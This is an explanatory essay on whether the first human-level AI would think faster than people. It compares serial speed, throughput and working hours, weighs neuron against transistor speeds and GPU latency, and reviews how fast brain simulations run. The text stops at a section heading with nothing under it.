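# Would the first human-level AI think faster than people?

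## What it means for a mind to be fast, and why the first human-level AI might be

Human-level AI usually means a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as a capable person. How fast it works is a separate matter. It might take a month, or a minute, to do what a good researcher does in an afternoon. Many writers on the future of AI expect it to be much faster than people, with estimates ranging from about ten times to many thousands of times as fast. Others think comparing a computer's speed with a person's is more misleading than informative.

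A system that did a researcher's work at 50 times human speed would finish her working year of 2,080 hours (40 hours a week, with no holidays) in a little under 42 hours, or about one working week. The number 50 comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which an AI company has 300,000 copies of its best model running at about 50 times human thinking speed by September 2027. Nobody has measured anything of the kind. The scenario separates how fast each copy thinks from how many copies there are, which people often confuse. In the story, all that labour speeds up the company's progress on algorithms only about 50-fold, because it lacks the computing power to run enough experiments.

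### Four things that people call speed

Today's leading AI systems are language models, and engineers use several terms to describe how fast they run. (The figures in this paragraph are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word email is about 400 tokens. A *forward pass* is one run of the input through all of the model's layers, and it ordinarily produces one new token. The email therefore takes about 400 passes, which must happen in sequence because each pass needs the token from the one before. *Latency* is the delay between the start of an operation and its result. If each pass has a latency of 20 milliseconds, the email takes eight seconds. A *copy* is one running instance of a model, working on its own text, so two people using the same chatbot at the same moment are using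 two copies. *Serial speed* is how quickly one copy completes steps that must follow one another, which in this example is 50 tokens a second. *Throughput* is the total output per second of all the copies on given hardware. If the hardware runs 200 copies side by side, throughput is 10,000 tokens a second, but each email still takes eight seconds.

Calling an AI "fast" can mean several things. Tokens per second, for one copy of the model, is the easiest speed to measure and the closest to a speed of thought. But a token is not a fixed amount of thinking, so a model that produces tokens quickly may still take a long time to finish a task. Many models now write *reasoning tokens*, text in which they work on a problem before they answer. A model that writes ten times as fast as a person, but writes twenty times as much to reach the answer, takes twice as long. *Wall-clock time*, the time measured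 by an ordinary clock, also includes waiting for programs to run and for people to reply, which a faster model does not shorten.

Running more copies of an AI increases throughput. A thousand copies can write a thousand reports in the time one copy takes to write one, but they help less with a single proof in which every step depends on the last. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* uses this distinction to defend the scenario, arguing that the same researchers working at a higher serial speed should achieve something more, even where extra researchers would add nothing.

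An AI could also work more hours than a person. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so a system that never stops has 4.2 times as many hours to work. The extra hours help it meet a deadline but don't make it think faster, just as a hospital gets the same increase by running shifts, without its staff thinking faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), counts freedom from fatigue among the advantages of machines. He writes that brains tire after a few hours of work and microprocessors do not. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage.

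Even a *brain emulation*, software that reproduces a particular brain's processing closely enough to behave as that brain would, could avoid working while tired. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) credits Carl Shulman with the idea of saving the emulation while it is rested, then deleting it when it tires and restarting from the saved version.

The factor of 4.2 between a 168-hour calendar week and a 40-hour working week is easy to overlook or count twice. A system running at 50 times human speed without breaks does 8,400 researcher-hours of work in a calendar week, or about four working years. *AI 2027* describes one year passing every week. The two figures agree if that year is a calendar year, including nights and weekends. A *speed multiple*, the number of times faster than a person a system is, therefore means little unless the comparison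 specifies what the person was doing and for how many hours.

Faster thinking also costs more. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* goes through the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning about emulations. An emulation that runs twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power, and so costs about twice as much, while its memory costs about the same. On this view, the owner chooses an emulation's speed according to what the work is worth, so how fast it thinks depends partly on how much someone is willing to pay. Whether the same holds for language models is an engineering question with a more complicated answer.

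### Speed superintelligence and its two relatives

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes from an online reading group on his book, compares them to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definition of a speed superintelligence, which "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

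Bostrom puts no number on "much faster", but his examples suggest that he had large multiples in mind. In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), he writes that an emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a brain would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. Sotala points out that even a 10% speed advantage gives a mind more than an extra month every year, enough to beat any rival with equal skills and resources.

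Companies show how collective intelligence differs from speed. According to *Are corporations superintelligent*, a large firm can design every part of a smartphone because the job splits into pieces that individual people can handle. But the firm couldn't write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move, however many people it employed. In an example from the reading-group notes, someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

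Speed is also distinct from quality of thought. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. A system can become faster without becoming cleverer. If the first human-level AI had exactly human abilities but ran 50 times faster than a person, it would already be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, assuming 50 times counts as "much faster".

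Definitions can also settle the question by accident. *AI 2027* defines a superhuman coder as a system that does the best human coder's job "but faster", and cheaply enough to run in many copies, so the first superhuman coder will be fast by definition. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), instead defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, with no condition on speed. It includes speed only in its definition of superintelligence, which should beat groups of tens of thousands of experts and also take less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". The speed of the first human-level AI is an open question only under a definition that leaves speed out, as DeepMind's definition of AGI does.

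### Two arguments that it would start out fast

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published by the research group AI Impacts in February 2018 and last revised in May 2020, collects arguments for expecting a sudden jump in progress around the arrival of AGI and replies to each. It counts an advance as a ten-year jump if the previous trend would have taken ten years to reach the same point. Jumps of more than about ten years are rare, and AI Impacts had verified only around five in the history of technology. Two of the arguments are relevant to speed.

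One argument for a jump is called "starting high". The count of rare jumps excludes cases where something exists for the first time. The first roller coaster trivially raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one, but it also raised "most joy caused by a roller coaster" from zero to some positive amount that nobody could have predicted from earlier records. Some first values are large. The first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build up to that from atom-sized flying machines. AGI would be the first member of an unusually new class, so it may set first values on several measures at once, and some of those may be high.

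The passage on starting high clearly applies to thinking speed, though it doesn't mention it. No human-level artificial mind has existed yet, so there are no earlier values for how fast one thinks, and the first value need not match human speed. Human thinking speed evolved under the constraints of living tissue, and engineers who build a mind out of other materials have no reason to arrive at the same speed, or even one near it.

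But this only makes the first human-level AI's speed hard to predict. It could as easily be a hundredth of human speed as a hundred times human speed. AI Impacts' own example fits either outcome, since the first aeroplane was wide but, as the article notes, did not go very far, fast or high.

The "uneven skills" argument suggests that the first human-level AI would be faster than people. To replace a person at some job, a system needs a minimum level of every ability the job requires. By the time its weakest ability reaches that level, its others will probably be well past it. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for all conditions, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Genewein and colleagues, writing eight years later with working systems to examine, treat the general point as almost settled. They argue that because current models already exceed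 people in many respects without being general enough, the first AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks". If machines are ahead on speed and held back by judgment or reliability, then the system that finally has enough judgment will be faster than the job requires.

### What would actually jump?

AI Impacts accepts neither argument. To the argument about starting high, it replies that first values tend to be large only on measures that nobody cares about. If a measure matters, some broader measure that people already track should jump along with it. For example, if AGI arrived with a new trait strong enough to transform the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit would jump too, and jumps of that size have hardly ever occurred in the long record of that ability. To the argument about uneven skills, AI Impacts replies that one kind of process replaces another all the time,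 so if this regularly produced large jumps, large jumps would not be rare. People also seldom have to hand over a whole job at once. Drivers got computer navigation decades before they got computer drivers, so navigation on the roads will not jump when cars drive themselves.

The people who made these replies still considered the question open. Katja Grace, who started the collection, wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) that she had so far found none of the arguments very compelling, but that many people who had thought about the subject disagreed with her and she was probably missing something.

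Whether the first human-level AI would bring a jump in speed depends on how fast its predecessors were. AI Impacts makes a similar argument against the claim that AGI would cause a jump simply because software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines in a day, but on each of them it replaces a slightly worse audio player. Similarly, if models just short of human level already write as fast as the first human-level model, tokens per second will not change when it arrives. Genewein and colleagues note that present models can take in several books in seconds, so fast predecessors already exist, at least for reading.

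The time a whole job takes can still change. AI Impacts leaves room for this by conceding that some abilities cannot be transferred. In its example, computers are quick but cannot drive safely, and there is no way to give their speed to a human driver who still does the steering. As long as a person has to do part of the work, that part limits how fast the whole job gets done.

Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, and a machine works 50 times as fast on the parts it can do. If the machine can do half the job, the whole job takes 51 hours, which is barely a twofold speedup. At 90% it takes just under 12 hours, a speedup of about eight and a half times. At 99% it takes three hours. The job takes two hours, the full 50-fold speedup, only when the machine can do everything. Most of the speedup comes from automating the last 10%, even though the machine works at the same speed throughout. Whether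 this would look like a jump from the outside depends on how long it takes to get from 90% to 100%. Over five years, it would be a steep but visible trend. If a single new model covered the whole range, it would cause a discontinuity in the kind of broad measure that AI Impacts says to watch.

The first human-level AI might be no faster than a person, because developers can trade speed for other abilities. A model that writes more reasoning tokens, or a larger model that takes longer over each token, may get right what a quicker one gets wrong. AI Impacts makes a related point about hardware. If more hardware greatly improves ability, developers will already be using a lot of it by the time they reach any given level, because they are unlikely to leave an inexpensive improvement until last. The same should hold for thinking time. A laboratory that wants to reach human level first has every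 reason to let its model think for as long as it needs, so the model may get there with most of its speed advantage used up. It might also cost much more than a person, though the next version could be much faster.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how much margin would be left. The raw speeds of neurons and transistors show what each material allows, though a mind built from fast parts can still be slow if it needs a great many steps. Brain simulations test the emulation case directly. The engineering of language models shows what a faster copy costs, and so whether speed comes with the system or has to be paid for. Dividing a model's measured generation speed by an estimate of human thinking speed gives a multiple, which is only as reliable as the estimate. *AI 2027* puts human thinking at 10 words a second, and using 5 instead would double every multiple in its chart.

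Timed comparisons, in which people and AI systems do the same task, are the most direct evidence on this question because they include the time the AI spends generating wasted tokens and waiting. But they can cover only tasks that current systems can finish, and on those tasks the systems already have ability to spare. If the AI's speed multiple holds up as tasks approach the limit of what models can do, the uneven-skills argument probably also applies to the first human-level system. If the multiple shrinks towards one, developers are already giving up speed to gain ability.

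## The argument from neuron and transistor speeds

Many people expect artificial minds to be fast because electronic parts are much faster than the parts of a brain. Bostrom compares the two in a passage of *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reproduces. Neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, fire at most about 200 times a second (200 hertz, or Hz). A modern microprocessor runs at about 2 gigahertz (GHz), or two billion cycles a second, ten million times the neuron's rate. Signals also travel faster in machines. Axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output to other neurons, conduct signals at 120 metres a second or less. Processors can exchange light signals at 300 million metres a second, at least 2.5 million times as fast.

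Bostrom uses the two ratios for different purposes. Signal speed limits how large a brain can be. For a signal to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain has to be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic one could be as big as a dwarf planet. A human brain, at a little over a litre, is far below that limit. The firing rate limits how many steps the brain can take one after another. Bostrom writes that anything it does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred sequential operations, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of operations at once, but many important algorithms don't split up that way.

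In this passage, Bostrom thinks many mental tasks would go far better if a mind could add fast sequential processing to the brain's ability to match patterns in parallel. He does not claim here that a human-level AI would think ten million times as fast as a person.

### A hundred steps in half a second

The count of a hundred steps goes back to the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, who worked together at the University of Rochester in the early 1980s. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) explains how it is derived. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to do a basic computation, so there is time for about a hundred steps of roughly five milliseconds each. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks,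 and were much less general.

Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, argued that a brain can't work like a conventional computer, which fetches stored instructions and carries them out in turn, because such a program would be many orders of magnitude too slow on neurons. He intended this as a constraint on theories of the brain, and stated it only for simple behaviours. At the same pace of 200 steps a second, an hour of thought has room for 720,000 steps.

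Feldman's rule also bears on the speed of artificial minds, though he did not intend it to. If the brain finishes a task in a hundred sequential steps, a machine with enough parts to do each whole step at once would also need only a hundred, however much happens within each step. If each step took one cycle of a 2 GHz processor, the machine would name a picture in 50 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), ten million times faster than a person. Bostrom's ratio would then apply to whole minds as well as to their parts.

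The argument's weak point is that it assumes one step per cycle. A University of Hong Kong philosophy page includes the objection to the hundred-step argument that the number of steps depends on how much each step does. Pressing "print" is one step for the user but many for the computer. A neuron takes in signals from thousands of others before it fires, and a processor does nothing comparable in one cycle. Feldman and colleagues accepted that electronic switches were a million times faster than neurons, but thought that connections were a much more serious problem for artificial systems. A neuron can link to thousands of others, while on 1987 chips it was unusual for one element to link to even six.

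### How often neurons fire

Bostrom's 200 Hz is a peak rate, and most neurons spend very little time near it. AI Impacts estimates that an average neuron in the human brain fires, or "spikes", between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Part of the evidence comes from the brain's energy supply. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, adapted an analysis of rat neurons to the larger neurons of the human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. According to AI Impacts, he worked out how much energy the neocortex gets from glucose, estimated how much of it is used to pump ions during spikes, and compared that with the energy a single spike uses. The result was about 0.16 spikes a second, or one every six seconds.

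The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only about 44% of its energy, so neurons elsewhere are presumably more active. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* uses this difference to extend the neocortex estimate to the whole brain. The result, which it describes as very rough, is 0.29 spikes a second, and probably less than 1.82.

Direct recordings give higher figures. AI Impacts cites a study of the visual cortex of cats and macaques in which average rates ranged from 3 to 18 spikes a second. But researchers find neurons by their spikes, so they miss the quiet ones. They seem to miss about 90% of neurons this way, so AI Impacts suggests dividing many recorded averages by about ten. Firing rates also vary widely between neurons. The recordings from unanaesthetised rats in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* follow a lognormal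 distribution, in which most neurons fire rarely and a few fire often. The simulated neurons in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* show the same pattern, with averages of around one spike a second.

A neuron's serial speed depends on how quickly it responds, which its average firing rate doesn't measure. A neuron that fires once a second can still respond within a few milliseconds when the right signals arrive. It would therefore be a mistake to replace Bostrom's 200 Hz with one spike a second, which would raise his ratio from ten million to two billion. The few milliseconds in Feldman's rule are the better measure, and Bostrom's 200 Hz roughly matches them, since it means one spike every five milliseconds. The ratio needs a larger correction on the machine's side, where one cycle may accomplish far less than one spike.

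### A thousand operations for every spike

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow for a neuron's spike doing more work than a single transistor switch in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. They write that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only a hundred times. At one billion switches a second, a transistor switches ten million times between two spikes. If the work of one spike takes a thousand switches in sequence, an AI on current hardware could still think 10,000 times faster than a human.

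They also explain why they think a thousand is generous. In the crudest model of a brain, every neuron is either firing or silent at each moment, and fixed circuitry could compute the brain's next state from its current one at the speed of transistors. Such a machine probably couldn't do a brain's work, because real spikes rise and fall at different speeds, and it couldn't learn, because its rules never change. So they imagine using hundreds of transistors to represent the state of each neuron. They then suppose that a spike goes through 999 interactions, each affecting the next, with no shortcut through any of them.

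Yudkowsky and Soares use the thousand operations to represent the information that a spike carries. They aren't predicting how many operations it would take to simulate a neuron down to its chemistry, and they leave out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Scientists don't agree on how large that computation is, they write, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in sequence. They present the calculation as being about how fast human-style thinking could go in principle, with modern transistors as a lower bound on one part of what physics allows.

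The speed multiple is ten million divided by the number of switches that must happen in sequence. If the computation that triggers the spike added another thousand switches, for 2,000 in total, the multiple would be 5,000. With a hundred thousand switches it would be 100, and the machine would slow to the brain's speed only if there were ten million. The conclusion that the machine would be faster therefore holds even if the estimate of a thousand is far too low. It depends much more on someone building circuits that do all the brain's parallel work at once, with signals that arrive in time for the next switch, and present AI systems don't run on anything like that.

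Yudkowsky and Soares end with the broader claim that computers can generally do calculations much faster than people not too long after people work out how to make them do the right sort of calculation at all. Their example is the pocket calculator. This is a claim about timing, which transistor speed alone can't establish.

### What a chip gets done in one cycle

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), the researcher Ege Erdil argued against the comparison using the performance of working hardware. He wrote that he often met people who compared a chip's clock speed with the firing rate of neurons and concluded that AIs think many orders of magnitude faster than humans.

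Language models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU's clock, a signal that keeps its circuits in step, ticks about a billion times a second, or once a nanosecond. Erdil first argues that a GPU finishes no useful computation in one tick. On the A100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020, the nearest memory on the chip can be read only about once every 30 ticks, and the next nearest only once every 200 to 350.

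A language model's work is mostly multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Even the smallest matrix multiplication on an A100 chip takes about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) because of memory delays and the overhead of starting each operation. That is more than 6,000 ticks of the chip's clock at its top speed of 1.41 GHz. A multiplication that small also leaves most of the chip idle. One large enough to get close to the performance on the datasheet takes at least about 100 microseconds, or some 140,000 ticks.

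The multiplications also have to run one after another. A typical large model has around 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in sequence in each, so a forward pass contains about 200. At 100 microseconds each, the pass takes 20 milliseconds, and one copy writes 50 tokens a second. Erdil assumes that the model computes two parts of each layer in parallel. If it computed them in turn, the sequence would be about twice as long and the model would run at about half the speed. Processing many people's requests during the same 20 milliseconds raises the chip's total output but doesn't make any one copy faster.

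The figure of 50 assumes that the owner wants to keep the chip busy. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing about 1,100 tokens a second. A large model could not run this fast on a single A100, because its matrices take longer to multiply. Most of the 20 milliseconds is therefore due to the amount of work, which engineers can spread over more hardware at extra cost. They have since done so. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* cites a benchmark in which Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, writes 1,500 tokens a second, 30 times Erdil's figure, on hardware from Cerebras, a company that builds unusually large chips for AI. Erdil had offered his arithmetic to explain why nobody had seen language models run much faster than 50 tokens a second. His explanation was reasonable for the GPUs of the time, but the limit does not apply to other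 hardware.

His numbers also let us compare sequential steps, which is fairer than comparing clock ticks with spikes. A forward pass takes about 200 steps in sequence, and by Feldman's rule a brain takes about 200 in a second. The steps are roughly alike too, since in both cases many units each combine a large number of inputs. A step takes the brain about five milliseconds and the busy GPU 100 microseconds, so the GPU is 50 times faster. At the 4.5-microsecond floor, it would be about 1,100 times faster. Both ratios are far below ten million.

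A system that takes more steps can lose this advantage. Suppose a model writes 1,000 reasoning tokens before it answers a question, which requires 200,000 sequential steps, as many as a brain takes in about 17 minutes. At 50 tokens a second, the model needs 20 seconds, so a person who sees the answer in ten seconds is faster. A commenter on Erdil's post compared fast machines to a motorcycle built from terrible parts, which will still outrun a bicycle. Faster basic operations let a machine match people with a clumsier method, though the method uses up some of the extra speed.

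### Could a brain run a language model?

Erdil also estimated how fast a brain could run a language model. He put the brain's computing capacity at about a million billion (10¹⁵) floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which are simple calculations such as additions and multiplications. An H100, the successor to the A100, has about the same capacity but draws 700 watts of power, compared with the brain's 20. One forward pass of a leading model in early 2024 took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations, so on these figures a brain has the capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense.

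This calculation measures throughput, however. If someone could rewire a brain's neurons to run the model, with one matrix multiplication per neural step, each token in a text would take 200 steps of five milliseconds, or one second. The brain could produce thousands of tokens a second only by working on thousands of texts at once. In serial speed, it would be 50 times slower than Erdil's GPU.

Erdil defends throughput on the grounds that tokens differ in how much thought goes into them. GPT-4 took longer to produce each token than GPT-3.5, but he thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any task of some difficulty. In the discussion under his post, he accepted that AIs can think faster than humans. But he rejected the factor of ten million and denied that the models of the day were faster than humans after accounting for the quality of their thinking.

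Another commenter doubted that FLOP/s is a sensible measure of a brain. For a chip, the figure describes how many arithmetic operations a user can have it perform each second, whereas for a brain it is an estimate of internal activity. Even if simulating every neuron takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a process that needs less computation might produce the same behaviour, for instance by skipping the parts that don't affect the result or by using less precise numbers. Erdil replied that better software may also let a model like GPT-4 run with a tenth of the computation one day, but it still makes sense to ask how much it needs now.

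The low firing rates matter more here than they did for serial speed. Feldman gives roughly 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each. If the average neuron fires once a second, 10¹⁵ signals cross those connections every second, which matches Erdil's number if each signal counts as one operation. With AI Impacts' range of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the total is between 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10¹⁵, and the number of operations per signal is also uncertain. At 10¹⁴ signals a second, a brain would have the capacity for 100 to 1,000 tokens a second.

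### How much faster could hardware go?

Other replies to Erdil concerned machines that nobody has built. One commenter compared the power densities of processors and brains. A high-end processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If it is a millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, a hundred thousand times the brain's roughly 0.01. Below about 5 GHz, engineers can trade power for clock speed fairly directly. The commenter reasoned that once someone works out how to run the brain's important computations in silicon, they should be able to run them at a far higher power density and therefore at a far higher serial speed.

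Silicon's tolerance for heat is an advantage, but the ratio overstates it. The commenter assumed the brain uses 10 watts, and with Erdil's figure of 20 the ratio falls to 50,000. Silicon also uses more energy per operation. If an H100 needs 700 watts to match a brain's 20, it uses 35 times as much, which leaves silicon with about 1,400 times as many operations per cubic centimetre. Even those extra operations speed up a single line of thought only if the work can be arranged to use them that way. The argument also assumes someone has already found out which computations matter, which may be the hardest part.

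An engineer who works on AI chips proposed copying the brain's layout, with a separate piece of hardware for every connection. A GPU has relatively few multiplying circuits and reuses them for different parts of the model. By the engineer's count, an H100 GPU has about 564,000. With the proposed layout, a model with 175 billion weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, would need 175 billion circuits and so about 310,000 times as much silicon, but all the multiplications in a layer could happen at once. The engineer estimated that such a machine would run one to two million times faster than a brain.

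The mathematics of matrix multiplication allows speeds of this kind. As another commenter noted, the number of sequential steps grows only with the logarithm of the matrix's width. A machine with enough circuits can do all the individual multiplications at once, then add the results in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. For matrices 10,000 numbers wide, this takes one round of multiplication and 14 of addition, while a well-utilized A100 takes 140,000 clock cycles. If each round took a nanosecond, 200 matrix multiplications would take three microseconds, which would allow over 300,000 tokens a second.

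This leaves out the time signals spend travelling. Erdil considered a machine with 10¹⁵ multiplying circuits, about one for each connection in a brain. It would cover about two square kilometres, and light takes more than three microseconds to cross one kilometre. If the whole machine ran on one clock, it could take at most about 300,000 steps a second. That is 300 times the 1,000 steps a second that the engineer had assumed for the brain, far less than a million times. The engineer answered that modern hardware doesn't run on one clock, and that some 10,000 chips would each run at full speed, with optical links between them and a cluster of chips for each layer. But signals would still take time to travel between distant chips, which would delay each token in much the same way.

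The delay depends heavily on the size of the model. The silicon for 175 billion circuits would fit in a square less than 18 metres on a side, which light crosses in 59 nanoseconds. If signals had to cross the whole square at each of the 200 steps in a forward pass, travel would take 12 microseconds per token and limit the machine to about 85,000 tokens a second. For Erdil's machine, where signals would cross a kilometre at each step, the limit would be about 1,500. A sensible layout would shorten the distances in both. Wire length therefore removes much of the millionfold advantage of a machine with as many connections as a brain, but doesn't slow the machine to human speed.

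*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* also lists less extreme changes: models with fewer layers, chips with stronger cooling and higher clock speeds, chips with one model's weights built permanently into the circuits, and hardware that computes with light. It includes a guess that together they could cut a task that takes 1.5 seconds to something like 10 milliseconds, a further speedup of 150 times. It also expresses doubt that anyone would ever need complicated programs that quickly.

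### From possible speeds to the first system

None of these objections shows that a physical law limits thought to human speed. Erdil's limits apply to particular chips and layouts, and the ones he calculated would still let a machine run many times faster than a brain. The comparison of neurons and transistors is therefore a good argument that machines could think faster than people, though it does not justify the figure of ten million.

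The first human-level AI will run on hardware that someone has already bought, and companies generally buy hardware for its total output. The engineer who described the dedicated machine did not expect anyone to build it, because companies can earn much more from the same silicon and electricity in slower systems that share their circuits. A chip with one model's weights built in would be a particularly poor investment while developers replace their models several times a year.

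Even when the hardware is fixed, the speed of its parts doesn't determine how long a task takes. In Erdil's comparison, a language model producing 50 tokens a second writes about 20 words a second, some 20 times as fast as a person types, while computers multiply 32-bit integers at least ten billion times faster than people. Both tasks run on transistors, but the multiples differ by a factor of 500 million because a language model does an enormous amount of calculation for every word. A pocket calculator is therefore a poor guide to how fast a human-level AI would be. Arithmetic is extremely easy for a computer, and research or management may take even more calculation than writing does.

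Some people who reject the clock comparison still expect a large speed advantage. One commenter agreed with Erdil that dividing a clock rate by a firing rate is the wrong calculation, but was confident that AIs would someday do everything a startup founder does, from reading up on tax law to writing job advertisements, at least 10 to 100 times as fast, except when waiting for other people. Erdil thought something like this would probably turn out true, but because of throughput or better software rather than low latency. The commenter allowed that it might be decades away and assumed some time to optimise the algorithms, so the prediction is about mature systems. For the first human-level AI, an ordinary GPU's 50-fold advantage per step is a better starting point than Bostrom's ten million, and a model that needed 50 times as many steps as a person would be no faster overall.

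## How fast computer simulations of brains run

Neuroscientists already simulate neurons on computers, so their results show how much of the speed difference between transistors and neurons remains in a working program. They report a simulation's speed as the amount of brain activity it covers per second of real time. A simulation that covers ten seconds of activity in one second runs ten times faster than real time.

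### One square millimetre of cortex

The usual speed test is a model of the cortical microcircuit, the network beneath one square millimetre of the cortex's surface. It has about 77,000 neurons, roughly a millionth as many as a human brain, and 300 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals. Each simulated neuron is very simple. It adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold.

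When the model appeared in 2014, one second of activity took several minutes to simulate. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition to speed it up. In *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), Rhodes and colleagues reached real time using SpiNNaker, a machine built from many low-power processors to simulate neurons. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021), Kurth, Senk and colleagues ran the model faster than real time on one ordinary 128-core server, shortly after another group had done so on a graphics card. For two servers, the paper's text gives a speed of 1.7 times real time, while its table gives 1.9.

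Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues hold the current speed record of 22.7 times real time, reported in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026). They used four IPUs, chips that the company Graphcore designed for machine learning.

| Year | Hardware running the microcircuit | Speed (times real time) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 SpiNNaker boards | 0.05 |
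| 2018 | 12 servers | 0.4 |
| 2019 | 12 SpiNNaker boards | 1 |
| 2021 | 1 graphics card | 1.4 |
| 2021 | 2 servers | 1.9 |
| 2022 | 345 reconfigurable chips | 4 |
| 2023 | 35 reconfigurable chips with custom links | 20 |
| 2026 | 4 IPUs | 22.7 |

Progress has slowed since 2023, and researchers are still well short of their goal of 100 times real time. They want that speed mainly to study learning, which takes a brain hours or days.

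### Where the time goes

All these speeds are far below Bostrom's ratio of ten million between the speeds of transistors and neurons. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so each second of brain activity takes 10,000 steps in sequence. At the record speed, the IPUs complete a step every 4.4 microseconds, which is 4,400 cycles of a one-gigahertz clock.

In each step of the simulation, the processor cores update their neurons, collect the spikes, send them to other cores, and look up which neurons should receive them. Schöfmann and colleagues found that updating the neurons took the smallest share of the time. A single spike may go to thousands of neurons whose records are scattered across memory, so on most computers the cores spend much of each step waiting for data. IPUs reduce the wait by keeping fast memory beside every core.

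The cores also must wait for each other's spikes before continuing. Extra chips leave less work for each core, but they don't make messages arrive sooner. When Schöfmann and colleagues used eight IPUs instead of four, the speed fell from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real time. On four chips, each thread of the program already processed only 2.7 active synapses per step on average, so there was very little work left to divide.

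To run at 100 times real time, a simulation would have to finish each step in one microsecond. Senk and colleagues note that an older network link takes five microseconds to deliver a message, and a modern one about half a microsecond. One program for graphics cards starts four operations per step, each with a delay of at least 2.5 microseconds, which limits it to about ten times real time however fast the card calculates. Senk and colleagues still think that dedicated hardware made with newer manufacturing processes could reach 100 times real time.

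### Larger networks run more slowly

Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated patches of 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex. The model had 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, and ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs, one for each area. The network for each area was not much larger than the microcircuit, which a single GPU of the same type had run less than two times slower than real time in 2018, though with different software. According to Golosio and colleagues, the main bottleneck in such simulations is sending spikes between computers.

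Better layouts could recover some of the lost speed, because signals in a real brain also take time to travel. Even at 120 metres a second, a spike needs 0.8 milliseconds, or eight steps of the simulation, to cover ten centimetres. Computers that simulate distant regions could therefore exchange spikes less often than those that simulate neighbouring neurons.

More detailed neurons slow a simulation down further. In November 2025, the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with 86 regions, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the list of papers on the website of Neulite, the software that ran it. Each neuron was a tree of hundreds of connected compartments. Anton Arkhipov, a co-author from the Allen Institute in Seattle, told GeekWire that one second of activity took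 up to 32 seconds to simulate. He considered this impressive because simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

Fugaku has 7.6 million cores, or about one for every neuron in the model. A second Fugaku would therefore have done little to speed up the simulation unless programmers had split single neurons between cores. Arkhipov said a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons, would also fit on Fugaku. But each core would have over 600 times as many neurons to update. If the time per step grew in proportion, one second of macaque brain activity would take about six hours to simulate.

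Simulations as large as a human cortex may soon be possible too. Golosio and colleagues estimate that JUPITER, a European supercomputer, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They extrapolated from smaller runs, although Futurism described this as something they had demonstrated. For the largest networks, they estimated memory use and the time needed to build the network, but not how fast it would run.

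### Activity without thought

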